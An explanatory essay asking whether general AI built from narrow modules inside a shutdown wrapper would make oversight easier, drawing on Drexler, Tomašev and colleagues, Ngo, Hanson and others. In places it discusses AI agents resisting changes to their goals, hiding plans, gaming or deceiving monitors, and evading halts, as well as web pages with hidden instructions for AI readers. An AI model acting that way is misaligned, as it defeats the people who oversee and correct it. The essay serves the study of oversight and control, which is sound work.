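# General AI built from narrow modules with a shutdown wrapper: does it make oversight easier?

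## What does it mean to build general AI from narrow modules?

A modular general AI is a set of specialised AI systems that together cover the range of tasks a single general system would cover. One part divides each incoming task among the others and assembles the results. One proposal for making advanced AI safer puts a supervising structure around such a system that can pause the parts or shut them down. Its supporters expect people to find a collection of limited parts easier to inspect and halt than one large model whose inner workings nobody can read. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and writers on the subject use several of them loosely.

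### Narrow systems, general systems and modules

Narrow and general AI differ in the range of tasks they perform. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI, defines an AI as narrow if it performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI performs a variety of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In the strict sense, a narrow system has no competence outside its own kind of task, so a chess engine cannot write a letter.

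A module is one component of a larger AI system, with a set task, set inputs and outputs, and its own permissions. A chess engine inside a larger system is both a module and a narrow system. But a module with a narrow job can also contain a general model, as when a developer gives a general language model the single job of reading balance sheets and withholds every tool except a file reader.

This happens easily with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on their surroundings to pursue a goal with little supervision. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents in a group may all be copies of one base model. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) sees no harm in broad knowledge itself, because a translation system may need to know a lot about the world to translate well, yet it still only translates. That is fair,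 but the safety of such a module then depends on its training and the limits around it, whereas the chess engine would be harmless outside its task even if those limits failed.

Modules exchange information through defined channels called interfaces, which can be tight or loose. A chess engine has a tight interface that allows only board positions and moves. When two language models write to each other in ordinary English, their interface is loose because almost anything can pass through it.

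### One task, four modules and a wrapper

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example in which four agents produce a financial analysis of a company, which none of them could have done alone. Agent A receives the request and delegates data gathering to agent B, which searches for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and the market news to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

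In this example A is the orchestrator, the part that splits a task and assigns the pieces to modules. Nothing yet supervises A or the other agents. Suppose the client is a bank, and it puts a wrapper around all four agents. A wrapper is the supervising structure that passes messages between modules, grants permissions, keeps logs and holds the pause and shutdown controls. When A needs filings, it now sends a message to the wrapper instead of contacting B directly. The wrapper checks that A may assign search work, records the message and delivers it to B.

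| Part | What reaches it | What it can do | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, orchestrator | The bank's request; results from B, C and D | Split the task, assign the pieces, write the summary | The web, code execution, the stop control |
| B, search | A search request | Look up news and filings on the web | The bank's own files, code execution |
| C, parsing | The filings that B found | Extract figures | The web |
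| D, analysis | C's figures and the market news | Run code on them in a closed environment | The web, direct contact with B |
| Wrapper | Every message and every request for a permission | Deliver or hold messages, grant or withdraw permissions, pause, shut down | Whatever happens inside a module between messages |

The restrictions in the last column follow rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose for markets in which agents trade services. Each agent would register a role that determines which tools it may call and which databases it may query. An agent that runs code could not directly call an agent with access to data; the request would have to go through a monitored gateway. Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents to make it harder to game.

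The bottom right-hand cell matters because the wrapper handles messages, and a message can look normal even when the work behind it is bad. For example, if D's code drops the company's worst year from the series, the log will contain an ordinary message reporting a rising trend.

Designers can also choose whether to put the orchestrator inside the wrapper. The bank in this example keeps its orchestrator, A, outside, so the wrapper can halt A like any other module. Another designer might make A part of the wrapper, which would then contain both the component that plans the work and the control that stops it. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a recommendation from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that kill switches run on a control plane separate from the agent,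 for example in the infrastructure or in the orchestration layer. Using the orchestration layer achieves that separation if the layer is ordinary software, but if an AI agent such as A does the orchestrating, a switch inside A is separate from B, C and D but not from A.

### Pause, shutdown and safe state

Suppose D is halfway through its calculation when an overseer notices something odd in the log. She can pause D or shut it down. A pause halts the work but keeps the system's state, including the loaded figures, the half-run program and any waiting messages, so D can continue from the same point if the oddity turns out to be harmless. A shutdown ends D's processes and withdraws their permissions, so anyone who wants the analysis must start it again.

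Both words describe what happens to the machinery, whereas a safe state is defined by the consequences. It is a condition in which people can leave the system without its causing harm. While the four agents only read documents and draft text, halting them at almost any moment leaves the system in a safe state, because the worst result is an unfinished report. Suppose the bank then allows D to trade on its findings. D buys a block of shares and is due to sell a futures contract a second later to offset the risk. If the overseer halts D between the two orders, every process stops, but the bank holds a position that can lose money all night. To reach a safe state, somebody has to place the missing order or sell the shares.

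Casper and colleagues allow for this in their account of interruptibility, which requires that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. They treat stopping and reversing as separate powers, and they make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. Some effects are hard to reverse. For example, no control inside the system can recall the report once the bank has emailed it to its clients.

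In a system with several modules, halting module A does not by itself stop a search that A has already assigned to module B. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated, and for a procedure to resume the work safely if the alarm was false.

### Who builds the system, and who can stop it

The same financial report could come out of three quite different arrangements, and people call all of them modular AI.

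In a single-developer design, one company writes the orchestrator, chooses the model inside each module, fixes the interfaces and supplies the wrapper. The proposal for narrow modules with a shutdown wrapper fits this case most directly. Tomašev and colleagues discuss it only briefly, because developers who set out to build a modular general system could at least include safeguards as they went. The developer can give the wrapper a stop control over every module, but it will usually share responsibility for the wrapper with at least one other organisation. Casper and colleagues recommend that the developer of the agents build the shutdown and override mechanisms, while the deployer (the bank) decides how serious an anomaly must be before anyone uses them. If the system runs on rented machines, the cloud company may help undo the system's effects.

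In a system of combined services, different firms supply the parts. The bank runs A, buys search from one company and document parsing from another, and runs D on a cloud platform. Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services is the fullest early account of general intelligence in this form. He describes a growing body of services, including the service of developing new ones. Each service typically delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His model allows strong or weak centralisation, so a market of many firms is only one way to build it.

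In such a market, each company can shut down only the processes it runs. The bank can shut down A and stop sending work to the search company, but it cannot end a process on that company's servers. The search company can switch off B, but it may not know which reports depend on B or what the bank does with them. Casper and colleagues argue that whoever operates the orchestration layer should keep coherent oversight across the whole chain. Here that would most naturally be the bank, but it knows only what it sends out and what comes back. If the parsing firm hands difficult filings to a subcontractor's agent, the bank may never learn of it.

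The last arrangement has no designer. An analyst's personal agent finds a search agent in a public directory, pays another agent for parsing and uses a third to run code. Thousands of other agents do the same for their own reasons, until the network routinely handles tasks that no single agent could, across a wide enough range of fields to count as general. Tomašev and colleagues call this patchwork AGI. Shared standards make it more likely, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol. Patchwork AGI might emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, and conceivably with no central orchestrator. People might also serve as modules, with the network setting the objectives itself and hiring a human expert for one narrow job.

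*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes technical infrastructure from which such a system could develop. Agents run on personal devices and other independently run machines, and cooperate through peer-to-peer protocols instead of a central platform. These agents already have general skills, so the paper shows what a network without a centre looks like but leaves open whether narrow modules would together form a general system.

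By default, nobody can stop such a network as a whole. The analyst can switch off her own agent, and a cloud company can cut off the machines it rents out, but each can stop only part of the network, and the remaining agents can look for replacements. Somebody would also have to notice that there was something to stop, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that people might not recognise a patchwork AGI immediately. They also warn that central oversight of large groups of agents may be impossible. They propose that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with automatic halts, which would amount to adding a wrapper afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues concede that others might try to capture the power this would give the market's operators.

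Real systems will mix these arrangements. A bank that builds three modules itself and rents the fourth, for example, no longer fits the single-developer design. But the differences still matter for the argument, because a proof that the wrapper can halt every module in one company's data centre doesn't establish that it can halt agents on ten thousand laptops.

### Oversight as four abilities

To oversee an AI system, people need to see what it does, predict what it will do, correct it and stop it. Legal definitions tend to focus on watching and intervening. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, requires that overseers of high-risk systems can interrupt them with a stop button and can disregard, override or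 reverse their output. Prediction also matters because a stop button helps most when someone can tell that harm is coming.

Having a log does not guarantee that an overseer will notice a mistake. Suppose C reads a filing in which the company states its revenue in thousands of dollars, misses the note that says so, and passes on a figure a thousand times too small. The log accurately records the figure C passed on. Casper and colleagues distinguish auditability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, the ability to understand it. A log of forty thousand lines may be fully auditable and still leave the bank's analyst unaware of the mistake until a client reports it.

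Once she has found it, she can correct the figure and rerun D and A from that point. This repairs only the one report. To correct the system, she must also change C so that it reads the units next time, and check that the change has not caused errors in D, which may have come to depend on how C behaved before.

Prediction is harder to test because it concerns cases that have not yet occurred. For example, the bank may want to predict what the four agents will do with a web page that contains hidden instructions addressed to AI systems. It can feed B a hundred such pages and count how often B obeys, but this does not show what A will do with whatever B passes on. Tomašev and colleagues caution that harmful collective behaviour need not be predictable from the known properties of individual agents.

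Stopping the system means halting every module and any work the modules have delegated, and leaving the system in a safe state. An overseer can have this ability without the others, since she can shut down a calculation she does not understand. She can also lack it while watching everything, if the agents finish before she can react. *Regulating AI Agents* raises this worry about agents that work and interact at superhuman speed and scale, and adds that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against them. Even where these measures are effective, they may still have a serious drawback, because the deployer wanted the agents to work without supervision.

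## Who has proposed it, and what did they promise for oversight?

Advocates of assembling general AI from limited parts have different goals. Drexler, who developed the idea at the University of Oxford, wanted a way to use very capable AI without building a single powerful agent. Others have designed modular systems mainly because they expect them to scale better or cost less. Tomašev and colleagues think networks of agents may become generally capable even if nobody plans it, and they want controls in place before that happens. Stop controls get much more attention in their work than in the earlier proposals, which rely mainly on limiting what each part can do.

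### General ability without a general agent

Drexler wrote his 2019 account of comprehensive AI services in response to a common picture of superintelligence as a single machine that rewrites itself to become more intelligent and acts on the world to achieve its own goals. He had already argued in a 2018 talk in London that the AI systems people were building were a better guide to the future than ideas about human thinking.

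Drexler's alternative starts from the difference between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for already being able to do the work. The two abilities are hard to separate in a person, but a developer can train a system, freeze it and release a version that no longer learns. Drexler concludes that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and that this ability can itself be a service. If a bank wants forecasts of shipping delays and no such service exists, a development service builds and delivers a forecaster. The forecaster cannot build other systems, and the development service needs to know nothing about the bank's investments. No single service needs general ability, because the pool of services has it as a whole.

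AI research fits the same scheme because it consists of tasks that people now perform, such as working out what a client wants, proposing a design, training and testing a system, and monitoring it after release. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, one at a time. Better tools would then speed up the development of even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good called such feedback an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and later writers usually imagined it inside one machine that improves itself. Drexler places it in a research process with many separate tools, none of which has to modify itself.

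He thinks basic research on algorithms and training methods could run fast with relatively little human guidance, but he wants people to guide applications closely because they affect the world directly. The fastest part of the process would then get the least supervision. This is safe only if a better training method does no harm until somebody applies it, and if people notice when somebody does.

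Drexler disputes the argument that many capable services working together would amount to one very capable agent. That argument usually rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Drexler says this result does not carry over from individual agents to groups of them. Two search companies that compete for the bank's business may each be consistent, yet no single utility function need describe what the pair does.

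The theorem also places few requirements on a single service. A translation system can satisfy it without having any preference about the future of the world. Money, computers and protection against shutdown would help with almost any goal that has no end date, but acquiring them would only delay a translation due at noon.

Drexler does not regard the result as safe by default. A comprehensive set of services could help criminals, disrupt economies and make it easier to build the dangerous agents he hopes to avoid. He also does not settle what conditions would make a group of services start to behave like an agent. This is a serious gap, because his argument shows only that a group need not behave like one.

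### Limits on what each part can do

Because the inner workings of neural networks may remain unreadable, Drexler bases his case for oversight on what people can control from the outside. Part of that control comes from how developers optimise a system. Designers who push hard towards one purpose leave out whatever does not serve it, which is why a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Drexler expects stronger optimisation to make AI systems narrower too, provided that the task is limited in space, time and scope and that the developer penalises both the use of computing resources and side effects. The argument fails if a developer optimises a system to earn as much money as possible, for ever, because almost any ability could be useful to it.

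Developers also decide what information each component receives. A system cannot disclose information that it never received and cannot infer, so it cannot pass that information to another component either. If module C in the bank's reporting system never sees clients' names and cannot infer them, it cannot pass them to module D, even if the two exchange messages in a code that no person can read. It is harder to know what a system can infer. Drexler points out that nobody could reconstruct an encyclopaedia article from knowledge of physics that contains no language. This is true, but it is an easy case. A module that reads a client's invoices could often work out who the client is.

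Overseers can also learn from the pattern of a system's requests. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it also calls one for making nerve poisons that could contaminate food, an overseer should investigate, even if she can't read what is going on inside the system. Drexler adds that developers can make such patterns more informative by giving a system efficient external tools during training. The system will then tend not to develop the same abilities internally, so its use of them will show up as calls to the tools.

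A fixed time allowance is a modest built-in stop, since the service finishes or runs out of time without anyone having to shut it down. But it does not prevent a client from immediately ordering the same service again. Drexler offers all these measures as possibilities for developers to try as they gain experience, and does not claim that any of them is sufficient.

An earlier version of the plan put a much stricter limit on what the AI systems could know. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed it as a way to gain time if AI became capable of rapid self-improvement before anyone had solved the problem of controlling it. He assumed that nobody could read the contents of the new systems and that people would use them anyway. He had outlined related strategies to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990.

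The method begins with an AI that can improve other AIs. One would normally ask it to make a system smarter. Drexler asks it to make the system smaller while preserving its ability to learn:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The first entry in the brackets is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites, and the third is the standard for judging the result. Minimum description length, the MDL of the title, here means the most compact version of the system that can still pass tests of whether it can learn a broad range of subjects after suitable teaching. The compression removes vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. It also tends to remove plans directed at the outside world, because any specific plan depends on facts about the world that a bare learner doesn't need.

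People then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject and control what the lessons contain. One copy might learn the structural and thermal engineering of hypersonic aircraft but no language, politics or geophysics. A second round of compression can remove its ability to learn anything more. Operators can also restart it from a saved state for each job, so it keeps nothing from the previous job. These specialists exchange only content such as mathematical expressions and engineering specifications, through fixed interfaces, and a separate specialist translates between them and the human users.

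Drexler considered the objection that a hostile system might hide its plans inside structures that the compressed version needs. He answered that the rewriting AI could build new, simpler structures and discard the suspicious ones without understanding them. This works only if the rewriting AI is trustworthy. He therefore assumed that the ability to improve AI would arrive before dangerous agents did, or that researchers could go back to an early, harmless version and develop it differently. He also warned that people could combine safe components into a risky system, so the design of the whole system would still need examining even if the specialists were perfectly controlled.

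### What changed after language models

Language models turned out to be almost the reverse of the distilled learner, because they contain a great deal of knowledge about language, people and politics before anyone gives them a job. Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one general model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He has also conceded that this weakens his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build. General agents now look easier to build than he had thought, and language models can readily play a deceptive or power-hungry character. He still sees no persuasive case for preferring one powerful agent, and he thinks generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can use instructions and further training to fit the same model to many narrow jobs.

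Drexler's open agency model of 2023 describes a set of roles and leaves open what kind of system fills them. For example, a company might want to build a factory, one of the projects he thinks the model suits. The managers give the goal, a budget and a deadline to several generative models, which produce different plans. Other models criticise the plans, perhaps one for cost and another for the risk of flooding, and the managers use those criticisms to choose a plan. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget, while other systems check the results and advise the managers when to revise the plan.

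Drexler expects this arrangement to ease several problems that people would face with a single agent. An agent with a goal may resist attempts to change that goal, while a planning model receives its goal as a prompt, and the managers can write another. A single agent may also hide its plan, but here the plan has to exist in a form that other components can carry out. People may be able to read it too, with some caveats, and they can reject any plan that is poorly explained. Limits on time and money leave less room for a secret bid for power. People can also keep correcting the various systems, whereas they might get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals. Alignment methods that usually work but sometimes fail would be less dangerous, because a bad proposal would still have to get past critics, managers and monitors.

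The external plan is the most useful of these promises for an overseer because she can examine it before anything happens. She may still miss the fault, since a plan can be clear about where the factory will stand but omit why one supplier receives every contract.

A reader replying to *The Open Agency Model* objected to the promise about goals, pointing out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The managers can give a planning model a new prompt in a moment, but monitors and agents set up for the old goal may keep working towards it.

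The new proposal also loses much of what made the 2015 specialists reassuring. Drexler says explicitly that dividing the labour does not mean each model has narrow abilities, and that very capable general models could fill every role. A general model that checks plans for flood risk can also write a persuasive letter, unlike an aircraft specialist that has never learned any language. Designers who want the earlier assurance would have to choose narrow models as well as narrow roles.

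### Managers, specialists and designed architectures

A plainer version of the argument, which circulated online in 2023, likens a general AI to a corporation. A manager system splits each request among specialist systems. To make a video, for example, it would get a script from a language model, narration from a voice model and pictures from an image generator. ChatGPT at that time often made illegal chess moves, but a manager that forwarded chess positions to a dedicated engine could beat any human player. Even if a general model eventually learned to play as well, it might still make sense to use the engine, much as people use a calculator to multiply large numbers even if they could learn to do it in their heads. Companies could also rent specialist systems that other firms had already trained and tested.

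The safety argument is strongest for the chess engine, because its tight interface would contain it even if it somehow became malevolent. But few useful modules are so restricted, and the manager certainly isn't. Supporters of the corporate picture admit that it would be tempting to let the manager modify its specialists and build new ones. The manager might then acquire the skills to improve itself, which would bring back the main danger that dividing the system was supposed to avoid, in the part that coordinates the others.

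Dollinger and Singleton (2024), in *Creating Scalable AGI*, describe a detailed design but give little space to safety. Their framework, Open General Intelligence, has a layout inspired by the brain. An executive area does the general reasoning, and an autonomous area runs learned routines, such as pedalling a bicycle, until the situation changes. Other areas handle inputs and outputs, short-term memory and long-term memory, and a fast communication network connects everything. Dollinger and Singleton want this division because they think existing models typically handle one type of data at a time and so cannot combine, for example, a patient's history, laboratory results and scans. But by 2024 some models already accepted both text and images, which weakened that premise.

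People would set the system's primary goal and instructions from an external administration area, while the executive could adjust only a limited set of internal settings. Dollinger and Singleton say the external area will maintain control and safety. They describe no shutdown control, report no test results, and do not explain what would happen if the modules failed to follow a new instruction.

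The internal settings include weights that balance the modules against one another at each moment:

w_t = softmax(g(C, E_t))

C and E_t appear to stand for the context and the state of the environment at time t. The function g gives each module a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Dollinger and Singleton leave the choice of g to future research. They plan to trace information flow, module activity and weight changes, mainly to check how well the system performs. This record could help an overseer find out which modules mattered to a decision. But if it showed that the image module had a weight of 0.6, she would still have to find out what that module detected and whether it was right. The executive is a general model, so this modular framework is not narrow.

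Another reason to build AI from modules is to save energy, time and money. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a lightweight orchestrator for this purpose. It would split up a question about a disrupted supply chain, for example, and send the part about storms to a small weather model. Developers could give the system new abilities by adding modules, such as an expert on customs rules, without retraining a giant model. A separate customs module might also be easier to test or remove, but that would be a side effect of a design meant to save resources.

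### General ability that nobody planned

The patchwork AGI hypothesis, which Tomašev and colleagues put forward in December 2025, also starts from an economic argument. The most capable models cost too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. This creates demand for many different agents, and progress comes to depend on better ways of routing work among them. The cost of connecting agents also matters. If it stays high, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later. If common standards bring it close to zero, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build the safeguards.

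Such a system could go unrecognised because of the way it would develop. A company that builds one general model can test what it can do, but a network has no single developer to run the tests and no clear point at which it becomes general AI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete together and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. Overseers could also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. These are sensible signs, but somebody would need to monitor many companies' systems to see them.

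Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. The most important is the design of the market where agents trade services. The market's operators would separate it from the open internet and from real financial systems, let information through only at monitored gates, and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof record of its transactions.

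Prices would discourage some kinds of harm. If 95 per cent of the text an agent tried to add to a shared database was redundant, the agent would pay a high fee, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The market's automatic halts would range from limits on individual agents to a pause of nearly all activity.

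The second layer is a set of minimum standards for each agent. Before entering the market, an agent would have to show that it resists manipulation, stays within its own sandbox (a closed environment that limits what it can affect), leaves an auditable trail and stops when an authorised overseer interrupts it. In the third layer, human overseers and automated systems would monitor the market as it runs, attack it to find weaknesses and reconstruct the causes of any incident.

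Law, insurance and international agreements make up the last layer. Courts could treat a group of agents much as they treat a company, which is liable as a whole even when no single employee caused the harm. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. Governments could tax excessive concentrations of computing power and agree on common standards, so that dangerous agents could not escape regulation by operating abroad.

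Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to provide robust protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet, because if the agents, the automated monitors and the AI judges all came from the same base model, one well-designed deception might work on all of them.

They nevertheless suggest that a multi-agent system may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. People can regulate transactions between agents, which pass through channels that an operator can record, tax or close, whereas aligning a single system means aligning reasoning they cannot see. This is plausible for a market that already exists and that agents cannot easily leave, but the unplanned network that prompted the warning has no such controls or records. The claim therefore supports building the market early, but gives little reason to expect that a patchwork AGI would be governable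 if it arose outside one.

Tomašev and colleagues expect difficulties even inside the market. The agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but each channel that lets them do so could also let a dangerous capability escape. Safety checks cost money and take time, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Human reviewers may face more decisions than they can examine, and a highly capable system might manipulate them. Tomašev and colleagues also say many of the measures still need to be developed.

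### The benefits claimed for oversight

The promises overlap more than the designs do. They rest mainly on argument, and on comparisons with companies, markets and ordinary software.

| Benefit | How it would help | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | A part lacks the knowledge, time or permissions to do much outside its task | Drexler; Tomašev and colleagues, through registered roles |
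| Readable interfaces | People can inspect the plans and transactions that pass between parts | Drexler; Tomašev and colleagues |
| Independent review | Separate critics and overseers check work that they did not produce | Drexler; Tomašev and colleagues |
| Replaceable parts | Developers can test, upgrade or add one part without rebuilding the rest | Drexler; Dollinger and Singleton, mainly for easier expansion |
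| Local stops | Overseers can slow or halt one agent, or one part of the market, while the rest continues | Tomašev and colleagues |

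## Is general AI being built this way?

The case for easier oversight assumes that the modules are narrow and people decide how to divide the work between them. By late 2026 developers often divided work among many AI agents, but in many systems those agents were copies of a single general model. In the best-documented case people still chose the main divisions, though even Drexler expects AI systems to take over this task.

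### Why specialists ought to be cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised agents to spread because businesses buy the cheapest model that is good enough. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, adds a calculation about training. The computing needed to train a model grows with the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and with the amount of data it learns from. Developers normally increase the two together, so the cost C grows with the square of the number of parameters N:

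C ∝ N × data, and data ∝ N, so C ∝ N²

A model one tenth the size therefore costs about one hundredth as much to train. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could pay for 100 models with 50 billion, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Drexler estimates that the smaller models would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar and could together store 10 to 100 times as much information.

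This comparison is too favorable to the specialists. Each of the 10,000 small models would have to learn language and basic reasoning before it could learn a specialty such as cardiology, so much of the extra room would hold copies of the same material. A developer who already has a general model can adapt it to cardiology with a little further training, known as fine-tuning, without teaching it the basics again.

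The calculation also covers only computing, as Drexler says. People outside the AI industry have much of the knowledge needed to build specialised models. A cardiologist can choose scans worth training on and recognise a bad reading, but few cardiologists know how to train a model. AI companies have concentrated on skills their own staff can judge, notably programming. Drexler thinks this mismatch held back specialisation, because the large amount of capital needed to make one general model bigger was easier to find than the time, expertise and cooperation needed to build specialised ones. He expects the obstacle to shrink as AI assistants help experts prepare data and train models themselves.

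### Does the work divide?

Specialized AI systems are useful only if someone can split the work among them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that many complex tasks can be divided into separate pieces. His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and general knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

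The bank's financial report is easier to divide, because the analysis module mostly needs a table of revenue figures from the parsing module. The question of whether the company's managers are hiding something would be harder to divide, because the answer might depend on a phrase in a filing that looks odd only to someone who has also seen the figures and the news.

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module of a general AI does and how it communicates. He did not deny that such a system could have modules. In end-to-end training, a developer trains the whole system on the final result and lets it develop its own internal divisions. By 2019, end-to-end training beat hand-designed structures on fairly simple tasks. Knowing that the human brain has lobes doesn't make a person's behaviour any easier to control.

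He also thought that many services would need the same abilities. People use much the same abilities to draft a contract and to plan a journey, so it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly. Designers are left to choose between powerful services, which are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones, which are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

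How serious the problem is depends on the size of the indivisible pieces, which the economist Robin Hanson (2019) called lumps in *How Lumpy AI Services?* A dangerous lump would be a set of tasks so broad that a system doing all of them could cause great harm if it had the wrong values, and so closely connected that dividing them would be very inefficient. Hanson compared the choice of whether to divide tasks with a company's decision to make a part or buy it. Companies tend to make a part themselves if it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or if they can't write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson noted that most scholars no longer share Marx's expectation that unregulated firms would become huge. He also expected AI systems with a very wide scope to need a lot of internal structure.

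The comparison with companies is weaker when copying is easy. A company that needs a lawyer and an engineer usually has to hire two people, because neither can quickly learn the other's job. One trained model can have both skills, and its developer can run as many copies as the work requires. Hanson's point about internal structure is probably right, but Ngo had already allowed for structure that nobody designed or can interpret.

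Drexler replies by pointing to how institutions work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay summarizing his views, notes that no single person understands everything about a spacecraft, yet people have built spacecraft that reached the Moon. This shows that people can divide extremely complex work, but they had little choice, because nobody lives long enough to learn and do all of it. A capable model has less need to divide the work, so the example doesn't settle which design would win a competition.

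Even if bounded modules could do every piece, something would have to combine them for new tasks, and on both Ngo's and Drexler's accounts that orchestrator is unlikely to be narrow. Ngo thought it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow complex plans over long periods, and that if it had goals of its own, it could use the modules to achieve them. Drexler accepts that the role calls for breadth. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he writes that "generality itself becomes a specialty", with large models keeping track of the whole task while smaller ones supply detailed knowledge. He suggests limiting what the orchestrator learns in training and giving it only selective access to outside sources, but warns that even an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources through other models.

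Drexler and Ngo also nearly agree about who will choose the divisions. Drexler expects AI systems to take over the design of these arrangements from people, and models to exchange internal numerical representations instead of text. The system would still have modules, but people might not have chosen them and could not easily read the messages between them. Ngo objected that requiring modules people could specify and understand would be uncompetitive.

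### From tools to agents

Competition may also remove people from the decisions between modules. A tool, such as a route planner, gives advice and leaves the action to a person, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will keep moving from tools to agents because agents are faster and will become more intelligent.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share s of the time a process takes, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed the process up by no more than

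1/s

If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading algorithm can at most double the speed, a limit that a rival can avoid by dropping the approval.

Gwern thinks agents will also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. In principle, an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can match the tool by not acting. He recognises this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

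Chess is a small example of how the human share can shrink. When people began competing with the help of chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, that the other side's program could exploit.

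Drexler's design faces less of this pressure than a tool that needs approval for every step, because his managers approve a plan and then let agents carry out bounded pieces of it. If approval takes one hour of a hundred-hour project, automating the rest can make the project at most a hundred times faster, which may be enough for someone building a factory. The pressure to remove people is much stronger in trading, because decisions come constantly. But Gwern's argument is mainly a reason to drop human approval. It gives little reason to merge the modules, since a thousand specialised agents could all act without asking anyone.

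Ngo feared that removing people would also lead to merged systems. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI devises or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep her. It might then combine its narrow systems into a single decision-making system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

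### What developers have built

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with predicting, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services instead of one inscrutable agent. This fairly describes how people use AI, but it doesn't specify what the services consist of.

Some systems do contain narrow parts. In Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford that Drexler describes, a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Many of these parts are about as harmless outside their task as a chess engine (a database can do little except return records), but the model that directs them is general.

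Other systems create their specialists by giving copies of one model different instructions, tools and information. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the software around a model, often called scaffolding, can make it better at one kind of task and worse at others. They also see advantages in using copies. An orchestrator can communicate directly with every copy, so the group needs few layers of management. The copies may also be less likely to pursue conflicting aims, though they may share the same faults.

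The May 2026 port of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, shows in unusual detail how such a system works. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the Claude model he used.

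The original program had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. He did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, each a loop in which copies of Claude did a piece of work, reviewed it and applied corrections. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns into Rust, and turned the discussion into a written guide. After more preparation, he tried the method on three files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. He then started the same loop on all 1,448 files.

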